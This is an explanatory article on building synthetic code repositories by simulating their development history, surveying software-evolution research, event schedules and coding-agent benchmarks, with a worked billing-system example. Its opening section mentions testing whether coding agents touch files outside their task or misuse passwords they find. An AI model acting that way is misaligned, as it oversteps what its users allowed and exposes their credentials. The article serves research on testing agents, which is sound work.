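# Growing synthetic codebases by simulating their development history

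## What it means to grow a codebase by simulating its history

Growing a codebase by simulating its history produces an artificial project that resembles software developed over years. Most software that people rely on was written this way: several developers worked on it, some of them left, the requirements changed, and each addition was built on the existing code. In the simulation, someone sets up a series of events, such as a new feature, a bug report, or a clean-up. Language models acting as developers handle the events one at a time, each time starting from the code left after the previous event. The result is a repository containing the project's files and a record of every change to them.

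The main use for such a repository is testing coding agents, which are language models with tools that let them read files, run commands and edit code on their own. Testing how an agent behaves, such as whether it touches files outside its task or what it does when it finds a password, requires a codebase, and the obvious sources all have drawbacks.

### Where the code could come from

Private company code would be the most realistic choice, but most testers can't use it because it is confidential and often contains live credentials.

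Public code is easy to get, but language models train on it. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. Human experts showed each model a bug report piece by piece, without the code, and checked its answers for details that were not in the prompt. Every model showed clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks, and in more than 18% it could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests. The team then disguised the repositories by rewording the bug reports, renaming things (QuerySet became LedgerSuite), reordering functions and rewriting code near the bug without changing its behaviour. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise did not lower pass rates on tasks newer than the models, so loss of familiarity explains the drop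 better than added difficulty does. The team tested four light or older models, and the numbers may differ for the strongest current ones.

The problem is less severe in some benchmarks than in others. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which includes refactoring tasks from public projects, screened for memorisation and found too little overlap with the original changes to suggest verbatim recall. A tester could also disguise a public repository, as Chen and colleagues did, and keep all its real irregularities. This is a serious alternative to simulation, but it requires a suitable public project, and a tester who wants a mid-sized firm's internal billing system may not find one.

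The remaining option is to generate the code, most simply in one shot: a model receives a complete specification and an empty folder, and writes the whole project. Models have become fairly good at this. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 186 such tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 5, solved 67.7% of them completely. For 11 of the 13 models, the longest stretch of reasoning typically came within the first 12 turns, in sessions that ran to dozens or hundreds of turns. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the agents having the full specification from the start. Code planned early by a single author who knows every requirement is likely to be uniform, but this is an inference, because the study scored whether the programs worked and did not examine their style.

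Models can also reproduce memorised code when they generate a project in one shot. Ding and colleagues based each task on a public project and measured the share of 12-token sequences in the generated code that also occurred in the original. For each of three Claude models, the share exceeded half on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, while eight of the 13 models never exceeded half on any task. A simulated project modelled on a famous public one could have the same problem.

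Purely synthetic coding tasks tend to lose what *SWE-Future* (2026) calls "repository pressure", the influence of a project's conventions, its maintainers' priorities, its dependencies and the tests it would accept. Simulating a history is an attempt to create that pressure artificially by making every change fit the existing code.

### Commits, branches, tests, refactoring and debt

Developers usually keep a project's history in Git, a version-control system. Its basic unit is the commit, a saved set of edits with an author, a date and a short message. Anyone with a full copy of the repository can read the commits in order, restore an old version, or look up which commit last changed a given line.

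A branch is a parallel line of commits. A developer typically opens one for each piece of work so that unfinished edits do not disturb colleagues. The developer then proposes merging it into the main branch through a pull request, which others review. Many projects "squash" the branch when merging it, combining all its commits into one. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes squashing as the most widely adopted convention in active, high-quality repositories. The main branch then shows one commit per pull request, without the false starts.

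Tests are small programs that run the code and check the result. A regression test checks that an old bug has not returned or that something that used to work still does.

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, for instance by splitting a function that has grown too long. Developers can refactor to remove technical debt, the usual name for shortcuts that make later changes harder. Often they don't, and the code grows by accretion, meaning that later changes build up on early decisions that nobody revised.

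### Why software in use grows and decays

The classical account of software evolution comes from Meir Lehman, who studied the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, Lehman (1980) noted that about 70% of US spending on programs in 1977 went to maintenance and the rest to development. Godfrey (2013) summarises the two types of program that Lehman distinguished. An S-type program follows from a rigorous specification that can be stated up front, while an E-type program operates in the real world and its requirements change with its surroundings. One-shot generation treats every program as S-type, but the code a tester wants to imitate is nearly always E-type.

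Lehman's laws concern E-type programs only. Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997), in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, give eight of them:

| Law | First stated | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I. Continuing change | 1974 | Developers must keep adapting a system, or it becomes less and less satisfactory. |
| II. Increasing complexity | 1974 | Complexity rises as a system evolves, unless someone works to hold it down. |
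| III. Self-regulation | 1974 | The process regulates itself, and measures of product and process follow a distribution close to normal. |
| IV. Organisational stability | 1980 | The average effective rate of work stays constant over the product's life. |
| V. Conservation of familiarity | 1980 | Average growth per release stays constant, because fast growth weakens people's grasp of the system. |
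| VI. Continuing growth | 1980 | Functions must keep increasing to keep users satisfied. |
| VII. Declining quality | 1996 | Quality appears to fall unless developers rigorously maintain the system and adapt it to its environment. |
| VIII. Feedback system | 1974, as a law 1996 | Evolution is a feedback process with many levels, loops and participants. |

Lehman's laws of software evolution are less well supported than the word "laws" suggests. The original data covered about 26 releases of OS/360. *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) tested all eight laws on nine open-source programs, with 705 releases and a combined 108 years of history. Only continuing change and continuing growth held for every program. The other six, including increasing complexity, the law closest to accretion, either failed for some programs or gave results that depended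 on how the terms were defined. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 1998) examined more than 15 years of changes to a telephone switching system with millions of lines of code, and found statistical evidence of decay that was mixed but on the whole persuasive.

A simulation in which every commit made the code a little worse would be unrealistic, because real projects differ in how much upkeep they get. Two other patterns that Neamtiu and colleagues found are more concrete targets for a simulation. Most changes fall in a small fraction of the code, and changes to interfaces (the parts that other code calls) are about ten times rarer than changes to the code that implements them.

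Lehman described the trend, but David Parnas, a computer scientist known for his work on dividing programs into modules, better explains the mechanism. In *Software Aging* (1994), he names two causes of decay. The first, "lack of movement", occurs when owners leave a program alone while users' expectations change. The second, "ignorant surgery", occurs when people who do not know the original designer's simple concept make changes that contradict it. Readers then have to know both the original rules and the exceptions. After enough such changes, the designers no longer understand the program, and the people who made the changes never did. Parnas adds that programs grow because new code is the easiest way to add a feature, that maintainers in a hurry let the documentation become inaccurate, and that repairs introduce new errors. He argues from experience and offers no measurements, but his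 two causes imply that a simulation needs events from outside the project and developers who do not know everything about the code they are changing.

### Irregularities and the events behind them

Organic code, meaning code that several people wrote over time for a real purpose, has recognisable irregularities. The case for simulating the whole development process depends on the claim that each irregularity comes from some event in the project's past.

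Mixed naming is the simplest example. Los Techies' *Combating the lava-layer anti-pattern with rolling refactoring* (2015) describes databases whose tables follow several conventions (tblOrders, Orders, Order, t_Order) because successive technical leads introduce new ideas and never finish implementing them. Mixed error handling presumably arises in a similar way. One developer raises an exception where another returns an error code, and no reviewer insists on either.

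When a codebase has two ways of doing the same thing, it is usually because somebody did not know about the first. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Commit*, observe that newcomers and coding agents rewrite helper functions that a project already has, because the current files show the finished code but not how it developed. They gave an agent seven tasks from an internal repository, with and without lessons drawn from 24 earlier commits. Across four rounds of the experiment, the agent's changes were 88% to 159% longer than the maintainers' own without the lessons, and 62% to 122% longer with them. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak support because the ranges overlap and seven tasks is very few.

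Migrations are left half-finished when a team runs out of time or loses the person pushing for the change. The software then has several technologies solving the same problem in different places, which Hadlow (2014), in *the lava layer anti pattern*, reports seeing many times in large, long-lived business software with high staff turnover. *A Study of Library Migration in Java Software* (2013) found that almost 10% of old projects had replaced one library with another at least once, compared with less than 1% of young ones, counting both finished and unfinished migrations.

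A comment goes stale when a developer changes the code without updating the comment. Wen, Nagy and colleagues note in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* that keeping comments current takes substantial time and attention. Developers seem to update comments immediately or not at all. In an earlier study of three open-source systems, which *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) summarises, 97% of comment changes came in the same revision as the matching code change.

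Tests cluster around old bugs because developers often write a test when they fix a bug, to stop it coming back. If most changes fall in a small part of the code, the fixes and their tests probably do too, but this is a guess because Neamtiu and colleagues counted changes, not tests.

Irregularities in a real codebase are consistent with one another. For example, the old error-handling style appears in the files that one developer wrote before leaving, and an odd test refers to a bug that also appears in the commit log. An agent with access to Git can check for this consistency, which flaws added to a finished program would probably lack. If a test shows the agent only the current files, added flaws might be good enough, and they would take less work than simulating the history. One could rename some variables and break a few comments in an afternoon.

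Re-enacting an event does not guarantee that the code will acquire the trait, which weakens the causal claim. Many of these events leave traces in the code because human developers are short of time. A language model can update forty comments as easily as one, and may need only one session to finish a migration that a real team would have abandoned. The simulation therefore also has to recreate the constraint, by limiting what each developer sees and how much it may change.

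### The general loop

Stripped of detail, the procedure looks like this:

```
start with an empty or very small repository

1. Take the latest accepted version of the repository.
2. Draw the next event from the event schedule
   (feature, bug report, refactoring, outside change).
3. Choose a developer: a persona with fixed habits,
   role, knowledge and model settings.
4. Give that developer the event and a limited view of
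   the code. Reveal nothing about later requirements.
5. Let the developer edit a separate working copy.
6. Run the checks: build, tests, review.
7. Accept the change, send it back to step 5 for
   revision, or reject it and return to step 1.
8. Commit an accepted change with author, date and message.
9. Return to step 1 until the schedule ends.
```

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) describe each step in growing a codebase as y_i = π(x_i, y_{i−1}), where x_i is the new requirement, y_{i−1} is the code from the previous stage, π is the agent, and y_i is the new code. In their benchmark, *SlopCodeBench*, a single agent keeps extending its own program. With several developers, π changes from step to step, and if a change is rejected, y_i equals y_{i−1}.

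The formula's most important omissions are x_{i+1} and any memory of the conversation that produced y_{i−1}, so the agent has neither. In one of Orlanski and colleagues' tasks, the agent builds a code-search tool, first for Python files only, then for JavaScript and C++, and later for searches by code structure. An agent that knew all the stages would start with a general design, but one that sees only the first may write Python-specific code that it has to build on in every later stage. Orlanski and colleagues stress that the agent's own code must carry over. If the experimenter replaces it with a clean reference solution between stages, the agent's early decisions can no longer cause later damage.

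The full loop with many agents already runs at scale, though for a different purpose. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoX Genesis, a system whose agents start from an accepted version and work in isolated copies. They submit their changes to a parent agent, which accepts them, asks for refinement or rejects them. Each agent's private conversation ends with its session. In one run, 1,019 such sessions over 123.4 hours produced a C compiler with about 220,000 lines of Rust. The aim was a working compiler, and nobody tested whether the code looked human. Genesis also gives every agent written notes on the directories it works in and lets it read the whole repository. A simulation would have to weaken both features, because they help prevent the misunderstandings that a simulated history needs.

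Some work goes in the opposite direction, from finished code to a simulated history. In *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026), language models invent a plausible development process for an existing repository, to produce training data for other models. Because the final code is fixed beforehand, the invented process cannot affect it.

### What the process has to achieve

Whether a simulated history works is really several questions, and a good answer to one says little about the others.

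Does simulating a codebase's history produce accretion, where later changes build on early decisions that nobody revisited? Some direct evidence comes from Orlanski and colleagues, who found that the share of a program's complexity in its most complex functions rose in 77% of their runs, but each run had a single author.

Simulating a codebase's history may not produce inconsistency between contributors. A single model can accumulate a great deal of technical debt while writing in a uniform style. Assigning it ten developer personas does not make it write like ten developers, since personas that share a model may also share most of its habits.

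There is also the question of whether a capable model would believe the repository is real. A repository could have both accretion and inconsistency and still be recognizably synthetic, perhaps because its commit messages are all equally careful. Messiness alone doesn't determine whether a repository seems real, since some real projects are tidy, though the usual complaint about synthetic test environments is that they look too clean.

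## Where the sequence of changes comes from

In step 2 of the loop, the simulation draws its next event from an event schedule, a rule or list that determines the next change, its type, when it happens, and which developer makes it. The order matters because a billing system that gains support for foreign currencies in its second week will be built differently from one that gains it in its second year.

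The sequence of changes can come from a statistical model of how developers work, a language model that writes new requirements as the project grows, or the history of a real project. Statistical models are best for timing, language models for content, and real histories for showing which changes depended on earlier ones. A working simulation will probably need to combine these sources.

### Statistical models of developer activity

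Researchers were simulating software projects decades before language models could write code. In *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, Steffen Herbold (2026) credits Abdel-Hamid and Madnick (1991) with the first model of this kind. It included staffing, schedule pressure, productivity and new defects, and could reproduce the behaviour of a real project. Smith and colleagues (2006) modelled each developer individually, with its own rules of behaviour. This literature calls simulated developers "agents", but they consist of rules and probabilities rather than language models.

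The rules have numerical parameters, which Honsel and colleagues proposed in 2015 to estimate from the histories of real repositories. According to Herbold, they showed in 2021 that parameters estimated this way can produce accurate simulations of how open-source projects evolve.

In *Mining Developer Dynamics for Agent-Based Simulation of Software Evolution* (2019), Verena Herbold mined the histories of open-source projects for developer activity, bug counts and software structure, and used this data to define developer roles with different workloads. In the simulation, developers in these roles create, change and delete files, and sometimes add or fix a bug while doing so. The simulation was meant for project managers who want to know, for example, whether a planned team will fix enough bugs.

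This first model reproduced the different roles, but it captured the dynamics of open-source projects only to a limited extent. Its developers committed at a fixed rate, whereas real contributors have busy periods and then stop contributing for a while. She therefore added a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a developer is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly (here, levels of activity). Each state makes certain visible behaviour more likely, such as frequent commits or messages, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. After three case studies, she called agent-based simulation promising, but concluded that developers' behaviour has to change over time because the simulated process is otherwise too static.

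To use this result, an event schedule should first sample each developer's current activity level and then sample the changes.

### A model with bugs, debt and releases

Steffen Herbold's model, which covers teams of human developers and AI agents, is the most detailed recent one. He built it to find the cheapest mix of the two, so much of it tracks costs, but the part that describes the development process would also suit an event schedule.

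Time advances in one-week sprints. At the end of each sprint, 22 numbers describe the project. Three count the features that are waiting, completed, and completed since the last release. Twelve count bugs, with four numbers for each type (minor, major and security): bugs still hidden, bugs found before release, bugs open in production, and all bugs that have ever reached production. Five cover technical debt and the queues of work waiting for a decision or an implementer, and the last two count tests and pieces of documentation.

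Agents fill eight roles: they implement features, propose changes to the architecture, fix bugs, refactor, review code, audit security, write tests and write documentation. Human developers supervise most of these agents and write code in the time they have left. Every sprint then runs through ten steps in a fixed order:

1. Divide the developers' hours among communication, supervision, architecture reviews, helping agents that are stuck, and coding.
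2. Calculate how much technical debt and the backlog of decisions slow the agents down.
3. Draw the number of new feature requests, and implement as many as the team can.
4. Add tests.
5. Draw the number of new bugs, then the number that tests, code review and security audits catch.
6. Move architecture changes from request to proposal to approval.
7. Fix known bugs, starting with security bugs.
8. Draw the number of new cases in which an agent needs human help.
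9. Update the technical debt, and add documentation.
10. If a release is due, move all unfixed bugs into production.

The number of new bugs follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, and its mean is the number of new features times a bug rate. For features written by agents, the rate rises with debt:

```
bug rate = base rate × (2 − δ)
δ = 1 − (1 − δ_min) × D^1.5
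```

D is the combined debt on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ_min is the share of normal speed that remains when debt is at its worst. Herbold's middle value for δ_min is 0.77, which comes from a survey in which developers said they spent 23% of their time dealing with technical debt. Agents produce about 8% more bugs per feature with D at 0.5 than in a debt-free project, and 23% more with D at 1. The survey did not measure debt's effect on the number of bugs, so applying its figure for lost time to bugs is an assumption.

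Bugs then go through tests and code review, and security bugs also go through an audit. At the middle settings, tests with the best coverage the model allows catch about 40% of bugs. With one review agent per feature and no debt, code review catches roughly three quarters of the rest, which leaves about one ordinary bug in seven hidden. Hidden bugs stay in the code until a release moves them into production, where the team has to repair them.

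This delay is probably the most useful part of the model for a simulated history. A bug introduced in week 3 might not be fixed until week 9, after developers have built other features on the faulty code. The feature freeze is also useful. For a set number of sprints before each release, the team adds no features, reinspects all the code written since the last release, and fixes what it finds. A commit history that followed this cycle would have runs of features followed by runs of fixes, whereas a schedule that draws each event independently would mix them evenly.

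The model's debt score would also need changes, because without refactoring it reaches its maximum of 1 too quickly to represent a slow decline over several years. The middle setting adds 0.06 for every feature and every bug fix, and each refactoring agent removes 0.06 per sprint. Without refactoring, the score reaches 1 after 17 features or fixes, which takes less than two weeks at the middle rate of 12 new features a week. At the lowest setting, with 0.02 per change and three features a week, it takes around four months.

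The arrival rates have better support than most of the other values. Herbold took the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects among those with at least 100 issues (entries in a project's public list of requests and problems) and an average of ten or more commits a week. The 5th percentile was 3 new issues a week, the median 12 and the 95th percentile 75. He uses these as rates for new features, but issue lists usually also contain bug reports, so a builder who uses the rates and adds bugs separately may count some work twice. Herbold also warns that the figures may not represent closed-source projects, which many testers want to imitate.

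All these models simulate counts and graphs. They can record that a team completed five features in a sprint, but they don't describe the features or produce the code for them. Neither Herbold connected a model to agents that write software, and joining the two takes more than turning each count into a written task. Suppose the model generates five new bugs for a week in which the agents' code contains only two. The builder can have an agent plant bugs until the numbers agree, or can take only the timing and feature requests from the model and measure bugs and debt in the real code. The second option seems better, because a bug planted to match the model's count has no cause in the project's past.

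### Requirements written as the project grows

A statistical model can determine that week 6 adds a feature, but not what the feature is. The obvious way to choose one is to ask a language model for "the next plausible feature", but the answer may have little to do with the particular project.

*SWE-Future* avoids this by basing its tasks on what a project's users and maintainers have already been asking for. The forecasting itself uses no language model. It takes the issues and merged pull requests from before a cut-off date, sorts them by keyword into features, bug fixes and refactorings, and groups those that share a characteristic term, such as "callback" in the web framework Dash. Each group gets a score:

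```
score = n + 0.45 × issues + 0.25 × merged pull requests
          + 0.05 × distinct labels
```

Here n is the number of items in the group, and a group needs at least two items and a score of at least 2.8. The formula gives more weight to user requests than to developers' recent work, so two issues are enough (2 + 0.9 = 2.9), but two merged pull requests with one label between them are not (2.55). A template then turns each group that qualifies into a general direction, such as "extend callback capability".

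The team tested the method retrospectively on 80 Python projects, chosen partly because they had many pull requests after the cut-off date of 28 November 2025. The forecasts used only evidence from before that date, and the team compared them with pull requests from the following six months. Of 260 forecasts, 58.1% were relevant to later work and 42.7% matched it strongly. Bug-fix forecasts were relevant more often (89 of 139) than feature forecasts (45 of 93).

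These numbers are less impressive than they sound, because the directions are broad and the judging was generous. For example, a change that replaced fixed waiting times with polling in the web server Uvicorn counted as a strong match for "recurring hangs". The study also gives no baseline, such as how well one project's forecasts match another project's pull requests. It shows that active projects tend to keep working on the same areas, which a schedule can imitate by letting new events return to old topics.

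Language models then turn a direction into a concrete task. One role picks relevant files, another writes the request, and others design the test and write a reference solution. The role that writes the request does not see the tests or the solution, so it can't phrase the request around a known answer. A simulation needs the same separation between the role that writes an event and the role that carries it out.

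One of the 200 resulting tasks came from inspecting the code of Click, a Python library for command-line programs. One function handled the German ß correctly when comparing words, but a neighbouring function used a simpler method that did not. The program therefore accepted STRASSE for "straße" but would not auto-complete it. This mismatch became a believable bug report. In a simulated repository, inconsistencies between developers could produce bug reports in the same way, without anyone having to invent a bug.

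The method has limits as a source of schedules. All the tasks start from a snapshot of an existing project, and none builds on the result of another. An empty repository has no past requests to forecast from, so the method could only work once a simulated project had collected some issues. Because the method extends existing demand, it can't produce surprises such as a new law or a supplier shutting down its service.

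*SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of long tasks for coding assistants that focuses on chained requirements. Its procedure also begins with an existing repository. Claude Opus 4.8 explores the repository with command-line access and plans a large task, divided into subtasks. The model receives an earlier task as a seed, along with an angle for expanding it. The new task must exceed the seed in at least two of four respects: how much code a developer has to understand, how much has to change, how demanding the requirements are, and how much outside knowledge they need.

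A weaker model, GLM-5.2, then works through the subtasks in order, starting each one from the code the previous one left. For every subtask it writes a user request with acceptance criteria, a reference solution, tests that fail before the change and pass after it, and tests that check whether existing functions still work. GPT-5.4 checks whether the plan has a realistic motivation and clear boundaries. If a subtask keeps failing, the procedure goes back to planning. The finished task then becomes the seed for a harder one, for three rounds in total. This produced 30 long tasks made up of 594 subtasks. The reference solutions for one long task change 768 lines in 10 files on average.

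This comes close to the loop of a simulated history, because requirements and code grow together. The differences come from its purpose of making difficult tests. Each round has to be harder than the last, while a real project may follow a major feature with a one-line fix. The planner lays out a whole round of subtasks in advance, so early requests may fit the later ones unnaturally well. The checks favour clear, well-motivated requests, though real ones are often vague. A failed attempt leads to a retry or a new plan and is left out of the finished sequence. A builder who wants an organic-looking history would have to relax all of these rules, and Deng and colleagues did not test what the resulting code would look like.

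### Taking a real project apart

The order of changes in a real project is plausible by definition, but it is hard to turn the commit log into a usable schedule. Many commits are trivial, a few are enormous, and neighbouring commits may be unrelated.

In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) cut the log by date. They collected the latest 2,000 pull requests from each of six popular Python projects, kept those whose tests fail without the change and pass with it, and joined the ones that fell within a chosen period into a chain. This gave 168 chains, each containing 3 to 11 pull requests and representing about one to three weeks of a developer's work.

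They also measured whether the pull requests in a chain depended on each other. In 48.7% of the chains, a later pull request used a class or changed a line that an earlier one had touched. These checks will miss some connections, such as two features using the same data file, but the result still suggests that successive changes in a real project are often unrelated. A schedule in which each event builds on the previous one, like the escalating tasks of *SWE-JOURNEY*, would look too purposeful.

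*EvoClaw* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate method, a pipeline called DeepCommit that rebuilds a project's history as a graph of milestones. Each milestone is a group of commits that together achieve one development goal. Arrows lead from each milestone to those that need it, and the graph has no loops.

DeepCommit starts with the commits on a project's main branch between two releases and discards those that change only documentation or similar files. It uses Git's record of which commit last changed each line to find commits that build on earlier ones. A language-model agent then looks for "seed" commits that introduced a new theme, and other agents group related commits with each seed into a milestone, using shared files, dates and references to the same issue. If a commit fits several milestones, a coordinating agent assigns it to one. The agents also add dependencies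 that the line records do not show, such as one function calling another, and split milestones that are too large.

The pipeline then checks the graph by building the code. An agent reapplies the commits to the old release in the graph's order, and a conflict usually means that the graph is missing a dependency. Other agents set up an environment for each milestone in which the code compiles and the tests run, with human experts helping on important decisions. On average, the pipeline got 87.1% of the tests ready to run. The resulting benchmark, EvoClaw, has 98 milestones from seven projects, connected by 109 dependencies.

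A graph is more useful than a list for simulation because it allows several orders. If milestone C needs A, and B needs nothing, then A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C are all valid. One real project can therefore supply many schedules that all respect its dependencies.

EvoClaw also shows that agents do much worse when they follow such a schedule on top of their own code. Deng and colleagues scored each milestone by combining the share of required new tests that the agent made pass with the share of changed test results that were improvements rather than breakages. Models that scored around 80% or more when each milestone started from the real project's code reached at most 38% when they continued from their own. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The agents kept adding new functions at a nearly constant rate, but they broke existing ones faster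 than they repaired them, and the damage spread to milestones that depended on the broken parts. Stronger models released since the study may do better.

If a builder follows a real project's schedule blindly, the simulated project can stop working, because later events assume features that the simulated developers may have broken. The builder can refuse each change until it passes its tests, or can insert repair work that the original project never needed, though each repair moves the schedule further from the original.

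The larger problem is that a schedule taken from a real project brings some of that project with it, which can make the result recognizable. How much it brings depends on the method. *Understanding by Reconstruction*, from ByteDance, has a model simulate the history of about 300,000 real repositories and replaces the files the model writes with the real ones, so the result contains the real code word for word. Each file also appears only in its final form, so the result has no early versions showing decisions that somebody later regretted.

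Shastry and colleagues let the agent write its own code, but their task descriptions include the names and parameters of functions and classes in the real solution, which preserves the outline of the original. Deng and colleagues had an agent derive requirements, averaging 1,348 words, from the real patches, and human reviewers checked that these did not reveal how to implement them. The new code is still added to the original project, and the features are ones that project actually added.

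A model under test could recognise any of these, since Chen and colleagues found that models remember much of the SWE-bench projects. A strong model may not even need to remember them, because it can find newer versions of the repository online with only a command line. *SWE-JOURNEY* gives this as a reason for avoiding public histories.

One way around this would be to keep only the structure of a real history (the kinds of changes, their sizes, and the gaps and dependencies between them) and have a language model apply it to a different subject. For example, the release history of a plotting library could become that of a billing system. None of these studies tried this, and some dependencies would make no sense in the new setting, but it would keep the strengths of real histories and remove most of what makes them recognisable.

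A sequence of changes taken from a real repository should come from the raw commit log, because published benchmarks filter theirs. *SWE-Future* leaves out version updates, formatting and documentation changes, and both Shastry and colleagues and the EvoClaw team drop work that has no suitable tests. This filtering is sensible for a benchmark, but a repository with no typo fixes or version updates in its history would look strange to anyone who has worked on a real one.

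### An illustrative schedule of ten events

In a hypothetical example, three developers, Marta, Owen and Lin, are starting a billing system and complete an average of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 changes a week. Their combined rate of three a week is the lowest of Herbold's arrival rates. Each change has a 50% chance of adding a feature, a 30% chance of responding to a bug report, a 10% chance of refactoring code and a 10% chance of responding to something outside the project.

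The evidence does not settle these percentages. Herbold's middle rate for human developers is 0.12 bugs per feature, while the forecasts in *SWE-Future* contain about 1.5 bug-fix directions for every feature direction. The figures differ by a factor of twelve, partly because Herbold's covers new bugs in newly written features and *SWE-Future*'s covers recurring topics in the issue lists of established projects. The only justification for the example's 0.6 bug reports per feature is that it lies between these two figures.

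Any source of random numbers will do. This example uses the decimals of π, so that readers can check it, and takes three pairs of digits for each event:

- The first pair, read as a fraction u, sets the waiting time in days: −(7/3) × ln(u). The average wait is 7/3 days because there are three changes a week.
- The second pair sets the kind of change: 00–49 feature, 50–79 bug report, 80–89 refactoring, 90–99 outside change.
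- The third pair sets the developer: 00–49 Marta, 50–82 Owen, 83–99 Lin.

The first event has the digits 14, 15 and 92, so the wait is −(7/3) × ln(0.14), or 4.6 days, the change is a feature, and the developer is Lin. In a real run, a language model that reads the current code would fill in the last column of the table, which the digits do not determine.

| Event | Digits | Day | Kind | Developer | Content |
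|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 15 92 | 4.6 | Feature | Lin | Create and save an invoice |
| 2 | 65 35 89 | 5.6 | Feature | Lin | Add sales tax at a single fixed rate |
| 3 | 79 32 38 | 6.1 | Feature | Marta | Export an invoice as a PDF |
| 4 | 46 26 43 | 8.0 | Feature | Marta | Record payments |
| 5 | 38 32 79 | 10.2 | Feature | Owen | Send reminders for overdue invoices |
| 6 | 50 28 84 | 11.8 | Feature | Lin | Give discounts to regular customers |
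| 7 | 19 71 69 | 15.7 | Bug report | Owen | Customers who have paid still get reminders |
| 8 | 39 93 75 | 17.9 | Outside change | Owen | The government changes the tax rate |
| 9 | 10 58 20 | 23.3 | Bug report | Marta | Old invoices show the new tax rate when exported again |
| 10 | 97 49 44 | 23.3 | Feature | Marta | Issue credit notes |

Lin is the least active of the three on average, but the random draw gives her the first two features, so the others have to build on her way of storing invoices. Her single fixed tax rate is reasonable on day 6 but becomes a problem on day 18, when Owen has to change code he did not write. If he just replaces the number, the old invoices become wrong, and Marta gets the complaint five days later. None of the ten events is a refactoring. Since each event has a 10% chance of being one, this happens in about a third of ten-event runs, and the shortcuts then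 stay in place for a while.

The draw can only schedule a bug report for day 23. If Owen's agent handles the new tax rate properly, the old invoices are correct and there is no bug to report. The simulation then has to look for a real defect elsewhere, perhaps by having an agent use the program as a customer would, or skip the event.

The constant rates are the other weak point, for the reason Verena Herbold found. A simple remedy is to give Marta a busy state with 2.5 changes a week and a quiet state with 0.5, and a 20% chance of switching at the end of each week. Her long-run average remains 1.5, but she now alternates between busy and quiet stretches averaging five weeks. During her quiet stretches, Owen and Lin would make most of the changes, including those to the code she knows best.

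## Adding features in stages, and what accumulates

Agents turn the ten billing events into a codebase by carrying them out, and the result depends on the information each agent is given. When Owen's agent changes the tax rate on day 18, it receives only that request and the current code. It has no information about the credit notes Marta will have to add five days later or why Lin saved a single fixed rate, so it can only fit the change to the existing code. Accretion results from many changes made this way.

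### Why the agent's own code has to carry over

The formula y_i = π(x_i, y_{i−1}), in which each version comes from a new requirement and the previous version, looks like this over three stages:

```
y₃ = π(x₃, π(x₂, π(x₁, y₀)))
```

Here y₀ is the empty folder. The agent's decisions at stages 1 and 2 are still inside the expression at stage 3. Many benchmarks instead put a reference solution r, usually the human developers' code, in place of the agent's work after each stage:

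```
y₃ = π(x₃, r₂)
```

Each stage now measures how well an agent makes one addition to someone else's code, and nothing accumulates.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the replacement. They took 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects and ran each task after the first twice, once from the developers' code and once from the agent's own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. In one sequence, an agent's first change split its input into lines incorrectly. The agent solved the next task when it started from the developers' version, but when it started from its own, it reused the faulty logic and failed.

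Most of this loss came from existing failures rather than awkward design. In two thirds of cases, the agent's code already failed a test from an earlier task. When the code passed all the earlier tests and did not already solve the next task, the agents did as well as when they started from the developers' code.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found much the same with newer models and chains of 20 requests. When an agent's code had passed the hidden tests, the success rate on the next request was at most 3.6 points lower than on human code. When the agent had made a mistake without noticing it, the next request failed about twice as often.

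Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They emptied functions in existing projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the old tests. Agents then usually did worse on a follow-up task with the rewritten functions than with the originals, by up to 13.1 points. Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain the gap, and small differences in input validation and error handling explained more of it. The models were older, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and each attempted a task only once, so the disagreement with the more reassuring results may partly reflect model progress or chance.

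This makes the acceptance check in step 6 of the loop important for a simulation. Good tests filter out most changes that would break later work, but they don't tidy the code, which suits a tester who wants a working but messy repository.

### How SlopCodeBench sets up the stages

Orlanski and colleagues designed SlopCodeBench to measure how code structure changes over a run. It has 36 hand-written problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. A checkpoint is one stage of the specification, after which the benchmark saves and measures the code. Each checkpoint starts a new session, and only the working directory carries over. The team evaluated 15 models in detail.

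The specifications describe only the commands, inputs and outputs that a user of the program would see. They don't name internal functions, classes or files, because those names would give the agent part of a design. The tests are hidden for the same reason. Events written for a simulation should follow the same rule, because if a feature request names the function to change, the simulated developer no longer makes that decision. The task descriptions of Shastry and colleagues would break this rule because they include names from the real solution.

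Orlanski and colleagues also dropped problems that did not test design decisions or that a strong agent could solve in one shot. In the remaining problems, an early choice is likely to matter later. Real projects also contain many routine changes, so the benchmark probably shows faster accumulation than an ordinary mix of work would.

### A search tool in five stages

The code-search problem shows how an early choice leads to later patches.

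| Stage | New requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for exact text or regular expressions |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files as well |
| 3 | Search by code structure, using placeholders such as `$X` |
| 4 | Add selector rules and automatic fixes |
| 5 | Add Go, Rust and Java |

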